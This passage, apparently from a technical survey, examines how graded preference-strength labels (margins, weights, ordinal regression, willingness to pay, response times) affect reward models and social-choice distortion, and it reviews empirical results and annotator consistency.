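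Different learned cut-points can reverse the result. Doubling their distance from zero lowers the ratio to 1.16, so A wins, while halving it raises the ratio to 2.31 and B wins more clearly. The learned distance depends on the rest of the data because it is relative to the noise in people's labels. Consistent labels elsewhere allow larger cut-points, which can bring the outcome on a disputed pair closer to a majority vote. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every label falls in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and cut-points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large cut-points, and its strength may affect which option wins a disputed pair.

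The second version, the all-threshold loss, sums a separate penalty for each cut-point. The penalty for a cut-point ζ is −log σ(g − ζ) when the label lies above ζ and −log σ(ζ − g) when it lies below. The gradients with respect to g are −σ(ζ − g) and σ(g − ζ), respectively.

This loss is less sensitive to the cut-points. If two cut-points are at ζ and −ζ, their forces at g = 0 cancel for a label between them and add up to exactly 1 for a label beyond them. "Slightly better" lies beyond one such pair, "better" beyond two and "much better" beyond three. The labels therefore have voting weights of 1, 2 and 3 for any symmetric cut-points, and B wins the example. Afsharrad and colleagues did not require symmetry when they tested this loss, so the match with their experiments is only approximate.

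*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses ordered categories, but for the rating of a single answer, not for the strength of a preference. Its model learns a probability for each possible rating s and maximises

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ P(chosen has rating s) · P(rejected has a rating below s),

where the sum runs over all ratings. The paper's argument is that a distribution with two peaks can represent annotators who disagree.

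Such a distribution can represent disagreement, but plain comparisons don't determine its average. Suppose A's rating is always 5. If B's rating is 4 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4, A wins 60% of comparisons and B's average is 6. If B's ratings are instead 1 and 6 with the same probabilities, A still wins 60%, but B's average is 3. The paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" for individual answers, which supply some of the missing information.

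### Comparing one preference with another

Annotators may find it easier to compare two preferences than to place each on a scale. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking whether someone's preference for A over B is stronger than their preference for C over D, where C and D may answer a different prompt. The reward gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

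loss = −log σ(d_strong − d_weak), with gradient −σ(d_weak − d_strong) for d_strong.

Training treats d_weak as a fixed number at each step, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. For stability, Chittepu and colleagues also keep the margin between zero and a maximum.

The two ways of selecting comparisons affect a divided population differently. In iterative sampling, each preference appears equally often as the stronger one, so a label gains influence only through its margin and the one-third limit applies again. In random sampling, strong preferences appear as the stronger one more often, which gives them extra weight.

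For example, suppose the preference between A and B is stronger than 20% of an A supporter's other preferences and 80% of a B supporter's. Under random sampling, it appears as the stronger preference four times as often for a B supporter as for an A supporter. The margins can change this ratio by a factor of at most 2, so B wins the 60/40 example whatever the margins are.

These weights measure strength relative to the annotator's other preferences. Like dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation, this weighting removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes real differences in stakes.

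### Distortion with two answers

The table compares the main losses on the 60/40 example. For the soft labels, the targets are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

| Loss | Weight of "much better" relative to "slightly better" | Fitted gap, A minus B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.41 | A |
| Margins 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1.25 | 0.26 | A |
| Margins 1, 2, 3 | 1.30 | 0.40 | A |
| Ordinal regression, cut-points 1, 2, 3 | 1.56 | −0.07 | B |
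| Soft labels | 1.8 | −0.12 | B |
| Squared error, values 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.60 | B |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.69 | B |
| All-threshold, cut-points 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.86 | B |
| Weights 1, 3, 10 | 10 | −1.90 | B |

A loss that favours strong labels too much will fail on other examples, so getting this one right does not guarantee low distortion. But if the weights are proportional to the true differences in utility, the weighted loss always picks the better of two answers. The total weight for A minus the total weight for B is then proportional to the sum of everyone's u(A) − u(B), so the fitted gap has the same sign as the difference in average utility. If annotators reliably choose the answer they value more, distortion is 1.

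Weights that are only roughly proportional to the true differences in utility still limit distortion. Suppose the weight per unit of true difference varies by at most a factor of c across annotators. If A wins the weighted vote over B, B's supporters lose at most c times as much utility in total as A's supporters gain. Any utility that people would get whichever answer won brings the ratio of averages closer to 1, so distortion is at most c.

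Margin losses have no such guarantee. If 67 people value A at 0.001 and B at 0, while 33 people value A at 0 and B at 1, A wins for any non-negative margins, although B's average utility is about 490 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as the 0.001 approaches zero. A weighted loss with a few fixed labels can fail the same way when the vote is more lopsided, because its weakest label covers differences arbitrarily close to zero.

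A fairer comparison assumes, as voting theorists often do, that each person's utilities for the two answers sum to 1. The difference between them then lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the labels divide that range into equal steps and everyone uses them correctly. If the weakest label has voting weight a and the strongest has weight b, distortion is at least 1 + 2a/b. This ratio arises when A's supporters are nearly indifferent, B's supporters would get nothing from A, and the weighted vote is tied. Checking the other possible ties gives these worst cases:

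| Loss | Labels per direction | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | any number | 3 |
| Margins 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 4 | 2.37 |
| Margins 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2.05 |
| Any non-negative margins | any number | at least 2 |
| Weights 1, 3, 10 | 3 | 2.12 |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Weights 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.40 |
| Exact differences as weights | no fixed labels | 1 |

Margins reduce distortion here, but never below 2. The best weights are proportional to the midpoints of the steps, so for three labels they are proportional to 1, 3 and 5. With L labels per direction, these weights give a distortion of (2L + 1)/(2L − 1).

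INF's weights of 1, 3 and 10 do worse than weights of 1, 2 and 3 in this setting because people on either side of a boundary between labels can have almost equally strong preferences. Suppose three people prefer A by exactly 2/3, which counts as "much better" and gets a weight of 10, while ten people prefer B by slightly less, which counts as "better" and gets a weight of 3. Each side then has a total weight of 30. If A wins the tie, average utility is less than half what B would provide. INF's weights would suit a scale on which "much better" covers much larger differences than the other labels.

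In the metric setting, Abramowitz and colleagues' best rule with one threshold counts a strong preference as 2.41 weak ones. Weights can reproduce this rule, but non-negative margins cannot, because they always count a strong preference as less than 2 weak ones.

### More answers and shared parameters

With more than two answers, even perfectly accurate weights can fail. Suppose annotators compare A and B only with a third answer, C:

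| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 people | 0.11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Everyone prefers A to C by 0.01. Since all the weight in that comparison favors A, A's fitted reward lead over C grows without limit as training continues. The weights favor B over C by 90 to 1, which gives B a lead of log 90, or 4.5. Minimizing the weighted loss therefore gives A a higher reward than B, although B's average utility is 45 times as high.

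Even with the weights, the logistic curve converts unanimous support into an unlimited reward gap, however tiny the benefit. Stopping training early would limit the gap. Comparing A with B directly would also help, but comparing every pair equally often is not always enough. Suppose half the people value A, B and C at 0.2, 0.96 and 0, and the other half value them at 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The weighted loss then ranks A narrowly above B, even though A's average utility is 0.40 and B's is 0.48.

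Squared error handles both examples correctly. In the first, it puts A ahead of C by 0.01 and B ahead of C by 0.89, which are the true differences in average utility. It works for any number of answers if the reports are accurate and the people who label each pair represent the whole population. Whitfill and Slocum similarly prove that, across prompts, training on squared error selects the best feasible model if there is enough data on every pair of answers. Their theorem concerns a single developer, so applying it to a population also requires people's scales to be comparable.

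These results assume that training can set each answer's reward independently. A real reward model uses the same parameters for many answers, so a change that improves the reward gap between one pair of answers may worsen the gap between another. Suppose a model's rewards depend only on length, and every extra 100 words changes the reward by the same amount, up or down. On one prompt, the longer answer has 100 extra words and is better by 0.5 on average. On another, it has 500 extra words and is worse by 0.2. If the model has to favour either the longer answer on both prompts or the shorter one on both, favouring the longer one is better, with a net gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

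Both squared error and accurate weights lead to the opposite choice. The second prompt affects the length parameter five times as strongly per unit of utility, so the two prompts push it by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and −5 × 0.2 = −1. The total is −0.5, so the model favours short answers. A reward model that could also recognise which prompts need detail would avoid this error. Large reward models are far more flexible than this one, but they may not be able to fit every gap separately.

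### What margins do when annotators agree

Margins change how far apart the rewards end up when everyone prefers the same answer, and were not designed to settle disagreements. The size of the gap matters because the tuned model depends on it as well as on the sign.

With unanimous labels, the plain loss pushes the gap upwards forever, but more and more weakly. If training effectively stops once the push falls to 0.1, the plain loss leaves a gap of 2.2 for both slight and strong preferences, while margins of 1, 2 and 3 leave gaps of 3.2, 4.2 and 5.2. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 leave gaps of 2.2, 2.9 and 3.4, which are closer together because the extra gap grows only with the logarithm of the weight.

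The larger gap can determine whether the tuned model avoids a bad answer. Amini and colleagues give harmful or toxic content as an example of what annotators strongly reject. Suppose the starting model produces a harmful answer 100 times as often as a safe one, and the penalty constant λ is 1. The ideal tuned model then gives the safe answer 8% of the time with a reward gap of 2.2 and 64% of the time with a gap of 5.2.

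Margins can also be too large. Wang and colleagues point out that when annotators mark an answer "much better" and the model already scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is still 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. Such a large penalty on a correct ranking might lead training away from that ranking. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) similarly concludes that a margin should separate good answers from bad ones without overly penalising subtle differences. It sets margins from the reward model's confidence, which avoids the cost of human labels but adds no information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

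## What graded labels have changed in trained models

Several research groups have trained models with and without strength labels and compared the results. They measure different things, which are easy to confuse:

- Preferred-answer accuracy is how often a model gives the higher reward to the answer people chose.
- Gap accuracy is how closely a model's reward gaps follow the strength of people's preferences.
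- Average utility is how good the resulting answers are for all users on average, including users who disagree.

Distortion depends only on average utility, so better accuracy does not guarantee lower distortion. In the 60/40 example, a reward model that favours A matches the preferences of 60% of the annotators, while one that favours B matches those of 40%. Favouring B therefore lowers preferred-answer accuracy by 20 percentage points, although B's average utility is 1.58 times A's. Gap accuracy is more relevant to distortion, but researchers usually test it against a single label per pair, which contains no information about how other people felt.

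### Predicting the preferred answer

Chittepu and colleagues recount that margins made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two answers were clearly different. But Meta left the margin term out when it trained Llama 3's reward model in 2024, because the improvement had shrunk as the data grew.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets the margin for each pair to the average reward gap predicted by an ensemble of other reward models. This requires no extra annotation, but if the ensemble has learned only from comparisons without strength labels, its margins add no new information about preference strength.

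Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 comparisons with each of the plain, margin and weighted losses. They tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better answer with a worse one. They then repeated the experiment with a model already trained on helpfulness ratings of single answers. The table gives RewardBench scores in per cent.

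| Loss | From scratch | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margins 1, 2, 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weights scored highest both times. Margins did not improve the overall score in training from scratch, and on the harder chat tasks they scored 78.5%, below both the plain loss (80.3%) and weights (83.5%). A difference of 1.2 points is about 36 tasks if all tasks count equally. Wang and colleagues report only one score per loss, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

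After training on ratings alone, the model scored 93.0%. Further training on comparisons improved that score only with the weighted loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

The differences nearly disappeared when the researchers used the same losses to tune a language model with DPO. On Arena Hard, an automated test of answers to difficult prompts, the plain, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The starting model had scored 55.7. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model raised the score to 85.0, so the training method mattered far more than using preference strength. The researchers had also removed the most disputed pairs from the data, so the experiment could not show how each loss behaves when people disagree.

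Afsharrad and colleagues tested more combinations in their 2026 study of ordinal regression. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They then tested the models on RewardBench and on a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, the scores in per cent are:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
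|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Weights | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric cut-points | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal regression, separate cut-points | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

Ordinal regression with symmetric cut-points has the highest average on both benchmarks and came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but the order varies considerably between combinations. Soft labels have the lowest averages, yet they beat symmetric ordinal regression by 3.9 points on RewardBench when the researchers trained the Zephyr model on HelpSteer2. Weights beat margins in only 7 of the 12 comparisons, so their advantage in the experiment by Wang and colleagues does not carry over reliably.

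The main comparison has no plain-loss baseline, but a separate test with one model does. Training with ordinal regression led to 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain loss. This is the study's most direct evidence that strength labels improve accuracy at identifying the preferred answer.

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately moved strength labels one step along the scale. Even when they moved every label, the average RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They present this as robustness, because the learned cut-points can absorb a consistent shift. But it also means that a good RewardBench score is weak evidence that a model has learned how strong people's preferences are.

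*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests grades given to single answers. The researchers collected 31,000 role-playing examples with the labels "good", "normal" and "bad", then trained models on these alone or together with the same number of general comparisons. The test had 500 questions with 5 to 10 answers each. The table shows the percentage of questions for which annotators had labelled the highest-reward answer "good".

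| Method | Role-play data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 48.6 | 51.2 |
| Bradley-Terry "with margin" | 49.3 | 53.4 |
| Ordinal model without grades | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Ordinal model with grades | 50.7 | 55.8 |

On the mixed data, the full method gained 4.6 points over the plain loss, but 2.9 of those came from the ordinal model without grades. The benefit of grades also depended on their quality. For general-purpose training data, an AI system supplied the grades and people made simple corrections. Adding those grades changed the average over four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size.

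### Predicting the size of the gap

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether their models could predict the strength label. On 448 test examples with seven possible labels, symmetric ordinal regression predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. For models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, the researchers fitted cut-points to the rewards after training, and these models came within one step 37% to 49% of the time.

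These figures can be compared with a rule that always answers "about the same". In the data that Wang and colleagues describe, 22% of the pairs have a neutral label and another 33% have a "slightly better" label in one direction or the other. If the test set has a similar mix, the rule would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one step 55% of the time. Ordinal regression beats this rule, but the other three methods do worse. Fitting cut-points after training seems to have worked badly, so the comparison between methods may exaggerate the advantage of learning them during training.

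When ordinal regression ranked a pair wrongly, the worse answer's reward was higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain loss. Some of this reduction may come from the scale of the rewards, because the ordinal method penalises large cut-points, which keeps its rewards closer together. Dividing any model's rewards by ten would also shrink its errors, but it would still rank the same pairs wrongly.

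Results from Chittepu and colleagues show that gap accuracy and preferred-answer accuracy can move in opposite directions. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by language models, and treated the difference between two answers' scores as the true strength of the preference. They then compared these differences to determine which of two preferences was stronger, and used that comparison to set a margin. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion parameters. The win rates are against plain DPO and were computed with a separate reward model, UltraRM.

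| Training method | Preferred-answer accuracy | Correlation with true gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Margins from scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Weights from scores | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Iterative sampling has by far the best accuracy and the worst correlation. It produces a model that gets more of the weak preferences right but fewer of the strong ones. Random sampling, which gives strong preferences extra weight, does not improve preferred-answer accuracy, but it produces the answers that UltraRM scores highest. A developer who chose between the two methods by accuracy alone would pick iterative sampling, even though UltraRM scores its answers lower.

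Margins also have a higher win rate than weights in this experiment. This is consistent with the advantage of weights when annotators disagree, because UltraFeedback has one overall score for each answer and so contains no disagreement.

In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences directly, using 5,000 comparisons from the same dataset. Random sampling again had the highest win rate, at 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins and 50.7% for weights. But UltraRM also learned from UltraFeedback, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of a sample of prompts. No people compared preferences in either experiment, so it is not yet known whether annotators find comparing preferences easier than using a scale.

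### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, to compare answers from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset that Anthropic had released. For each pair, the annotators ranked the answers and entered the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. For some judgments, they valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgments.

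The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical payments. The annotators said informally that the extra question made each item take about 6% to 10% longer.

In the first of three checks on the numbers, the researchers rescaled each annotator's values to the same spread and plotted them together. The distribution had a single peak and few extreme values, which they took as a sign that differences in scale were not causing serious problems. It was also more peaked than a logistic curve, which they counted as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That inference is weak because the model describes the noise in repeated judgments of one pair, while the plot combines many pairs whose true gaps could follow any distribution.

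Next, they drew one high-value pair and one low-value pair at random. In the high-value pair, worth 6.34 on the rescaled measure, one answer explained common data structures and the other consisted only of a spreadsheet error message. In the low-value pair, worth 0.13, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative. Both values are sensible, though two examples are weak evidence.

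The last check compared ordinary DPO with CDPO, a version that fits reward gaps to willingness to pay by squared error. On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error was 55.92% lower. This shows that the willingness-to-pay labels follow a pattern a model can learn, since pure noise would not help it predict new judgments. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because CDPO trains on the same kind of number that the test uses, whereas DPO has no information about the scale of those numbers. Rescaling DPO's gaps to fit willingness to pay before the test would have shown how much of the difference came from scale alone.

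Three training experiments followed. In the simplest, two models differed on only three prompts, and training determined the mix of the two models. Annotators compared the answers to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. As in the medical-error example, one large improvement could outweigh small ones on the other two prompts.

CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, counting both as right when the annotator liked the two models equally. This is good evidence that willingness to pay captures how people trade one prompt off against another. Each trial used a single annotator's verdict, so the test doesn't show what to do when annotators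 disagree.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of human annotators. Whitfill and Slocum tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with each method, giving CDPO the exact reward gap for each pair and DPO only the direction of that gap. CDPO's gain in average reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Conditions were nearly ideal, because the labels contained no reporting errors and came from the same reward model used to score the results.

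The third experiment used the human judgments in CardinalPrefs as training data. The table shows how often each method favoured the preferred answer on held-out pairs. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

| Held-out pairs | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
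| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But most of these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The style results match six and five correct answers out of nine, so that sample may have been very small.

The results also vary widely with λ, the constant that sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses λ = 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred answer in 65.0% of pairs and DPO in 50.0%. At 0.25, both did so in 34.0%. A model trained on people's preferences should not do so much worse than guessing, which suggests that something besides the labels affected these runs.

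On Arena Hard, CDPO beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of comparisons and DPO did so in 3.8%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. The simple mixing experiment is therefore still the strongest evidence for human willingness-to-pay labels.

### Strength from response times and agreement

Instead of asking for strength, a developer can try to infer it. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, start from the observation that people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Raw response times are unreliable because some annotators are quicker than others and some answers take longer to read. The ResponseRank method therefore uses only the order of the times within groups of similar comparisons:

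1. It groups the comparisons, for example by annotator.
2. Within each group, it ranks them from the fastest to the slowest.
3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom.
4. It trains the reward model to make this ranking as probable as possible.

The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a ranking by building it from the top down, picking each item from those left with probability proportional to e^gap. Suppose two comparisons have predicted gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, and the imaginary comparison, with a gap of zero, ranks last. The ranking with the larger gap first has probability 0.42, and the one with the smaller gap first has probability 0.17. Including the imaginary comparison favors scoring the preferred answer higher, since its lead must be more than zero to rank above the imaginary one. When a group has only one real comparison, the method reduces to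 the plain loss.

ResponseRank can, in principle, let a minority with strong preferences win. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose each annotator in the 60/40 example also compares another pair, and all predicted gaps start at zero. The higher-ranked comparison pushes its reward gap upwards with a force of 2/3, and the lower-ranked one with a force of 1/6. If the choice between A and B ranks higher for B's supporters and lower for A's, each supporter of B has four times as much influence as each supporter of A, so B wins. The ratio falls towards 2 as the predicted gap for the other pair grows, but it stays above the 1.5 required for B to win.

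Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation to measure gap accuracy separately from preferred-answer accuracy. It is the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted utility differences. If three true gaps are 1, 2 and 3, a model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 scores a perfect 1. So does a model that predicts −2, −4 and −6, even though it gets every preference backwards. The researchers used the measure on simulated data because calculating it requires the true utilities.

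In those simulations, annotators worked at different speeds and chose with some noise. ResponseRank had higher gap accuracy than the plain loss and matched its performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Ranking across all annotators instead of within groups removed most of the advantage, and shuffling the response times made the results much worse.

Response times worked poorly on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers, with four annotations per pair. The annotators also marked each preference as clear or slight. The researchers tried several sources of strength and ran each version 30 times. Tests on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, gave these results:

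- Ranking pairs by agreement among the four annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 points over the plain loss.
- Ranking them by the stated labels, "clear" or "slight", improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response times did worse than stated strength, perhaps because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

Stated strength labels may still be useful despite their weak result. The method can rank comparisons only when their labels differ, and there were only two labels here, fewer than on most standard scales. On MultiPref's own test set, even random strength rankings beat the plain loss with the same amount of training, so some of the benefit there came from the ranking method.

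Agreement among annotators may help a reward model's accuracy without lowering distortion. For example, four annotators might all prefer one answer by 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, while on another pair three prefer A by 0.1 and the fourth prefers B by 0.9. If agreement is used to measure strength, the first preference counts as stronger, although the second pair has far more at stake. The second pair also counts as a weak but genuine preference for A, even though B has the higher average utility. Agreement measures how lopsided a vote is, which plain comparisons already show if enough people judge the same pair.

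Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on simulated robots and driving, where the true reward is known. More accurate reward models generally led to better behaviour, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Average utility when people disagree

The table lists the outcomes that each study of graded or inferred strength measured.

| Study | Preferred-answer accuracy | Standard for gap accuracy |
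|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Yes | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Not measured |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Yes | Combined strength label for each pair |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Yes | Quality grades for single answers |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Yes | Scores from language models |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Yes | One annotator's willingness to pay |
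| Kaufmann and colleagues | Yes | Simulated utilities |

None of these studies measures average utility across people who disagree. Searches of preprints since June 2025 also found no experiment that trains a model on strength labels and measures this outcome. The simulated experiment by Whitfill and Slocum comes closest, but it averages over prompts for a single artificial judge. Their human data could not be used to measure this outcome either, because each training pair has only one annotator.

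*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim, arguing that training should allow for differences in how strongly people feel. Its method infers a distribution of choice sharpness from plain comparisons. The study measured how much more probable the model made the preferred answer, and the method improved the average of this measure across demographic groups on PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 annotators. This measure does not show how much anyone gained from the preferred answer.

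MixDPO also cannot reverse a majority vote on a single pair. It uses the same distribution of sharpness for every comparison, so when two answers have equal rewards, annotators who choose different answers have equal and opposite effects on training. In the 60/40 example, the best fit still gives A a 60% chance of winning, however the sharpness varies.

In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) have AI systems predict the preferences of many simulated users, then decide which predictions to replace with true labels. They aim to optimise what they call social welfare, where a user's "utility" is the accuracy of the labels that represent them. With true labels for 20% of comparisons, their method closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between training on AI labels and training on true ones. The labels are binary, so they do not record who has more at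 stake.

Brodkey and colleagues measured average utility, using ratings of coffees and model answers, but their methods learned from plain comparisons. A researcher could extend their experiment by turning each person's ratings into strength labels, training with several losses, and calculating the average rating other people gave the chosen option. Halpern and colleagues note that distortion depends jointly on the feedback, the rule that combines it, and the set of models that training can choose from. To isolate the effect of strength labels, the experiment would have to keep the rule and the set of models fixed.

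Such a test would still assume that people's labels match their ratings. A test with real labels would need several people's judgments of each pair, plus a separate measure of how much they value each answer. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and labels for clear and slight preferences, so it lacks only the measure of value.

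## How consistently annotators report preference strength

Strength labels can lower distortion only if annotators report strength consistently. Consistency can mean four different things:

| Kind of consistency | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repetition | One person gives the same pair the same label on two occasions |
| Direction | Different people prefer the same answer |
| Strength | People who prefer the same answer also agree on how much better it is |
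| Triples | One person's labels for A and B, B and C, and A and C fit together |

Annotators can disagree with each other even when their labels are accurate. In the 60/40 example, the two camps disagree on both direction and strength, although everyone reports their utilities faithfully. But if annotators label the same comparison differently when they see it again, their labels are at least partly noise.

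### The same person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct test. Ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 15 percentage points higher for strong preferences, but this difference could be due to chance because its standard error is about 11 points.

That test covered only the direction of preference. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often annotators give the same strength label when shown the same two model answers again. Whitfill and Slocum checked other things about their willingness-to-pay labels, such as whether a model could learn them.

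Studies of similar tasks give a rough idea of how consistently annotators report preference strength. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. That is good stability for a similarity rating, but a one-point shift on a five-option preference scale can turn "slightly better" into "much better". In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators gave duplicated questions exactly the same score 82% of the time.

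In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found less stability in PRISM, whose annotators rate single answers on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs in which the same person rated nearly identical material, 136 (20%) had scores that differed by at least 15 points. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs, the rate was 55%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a repeat.

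In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 cases the annotator had no real opinion to report, and that in 14 the annotator formed a preference on the spot from whatever stood out. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view. They selected all 44 because the scores differed, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

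Survey researchers have long known of such problems. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Converse reported in 1964 that people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic described people who chose A over B but gave B the higher numerical rating. A developer who infers preference strength by subtracting two ratings may therefore get even the direction of the preference wrong.

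### Agreement about the better answer

Two people who judge the same pair of answers usually prefer the same one, but they often disagree. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) found that pairs of annotators agreed in 72% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that new annotators matched the original preference label 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

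Experts also disagree with one another. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers make 1,530 comparisons of legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the work at each level, which may explain some of the disagreement.

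Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed versions of two datasets that still included disputed pairs. Even without counting pairs on which annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

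Comparing two answers is often more reliable than rating each one separately. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also scored some of the work against detailed lists of criteria. Their comparisons favoured the work of higher intended quality 67% of the time, and their scores did so 54% of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a score took 4.7. But the better work was usually longer. Yang and colleagues used an experiment that reversed which document was longer to estimate that length accounted for about two thirds of the above-chance preference for higher quality.

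Comparisons are not always better. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators judged whether sentences were prejudiced against autistic people. Comparing sentences produced the lowest agreement of the methods tested and took twice as long as using a scale.

To give a strength label, an annotator compares the answers and then rates the difference. Annotators can use the rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators gave the lowest or highest of five scores to 10% of the items, while others did so for 81%. Comparing answers may therefore make the direction of a preference more reliable without making its reported strength more reliable.

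### Agreement about strength

Researchers usually summarise agreement on strength with a weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The general formula, which *SHOE* (2026) sets out, is

κ = 1 − Σ w·O / Σ w·E.

The sums run over all combinations of two labels. O is how often a combination occurs, E is how often it would occur by chance, and w is its penalty. With quadratic weights, w is the squared difference between the labels, so kappa is 1 minus the average squared difference divided by the average expected by chance.

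NVIDIA's scale runs from −3 for "response 1 is much better" to 3 for "response 2 is much better", with no zero. Suppose three annotators label four pairs on this scale:

| | Annotator X | Annotator Y | Annotator Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Pair 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Pair 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

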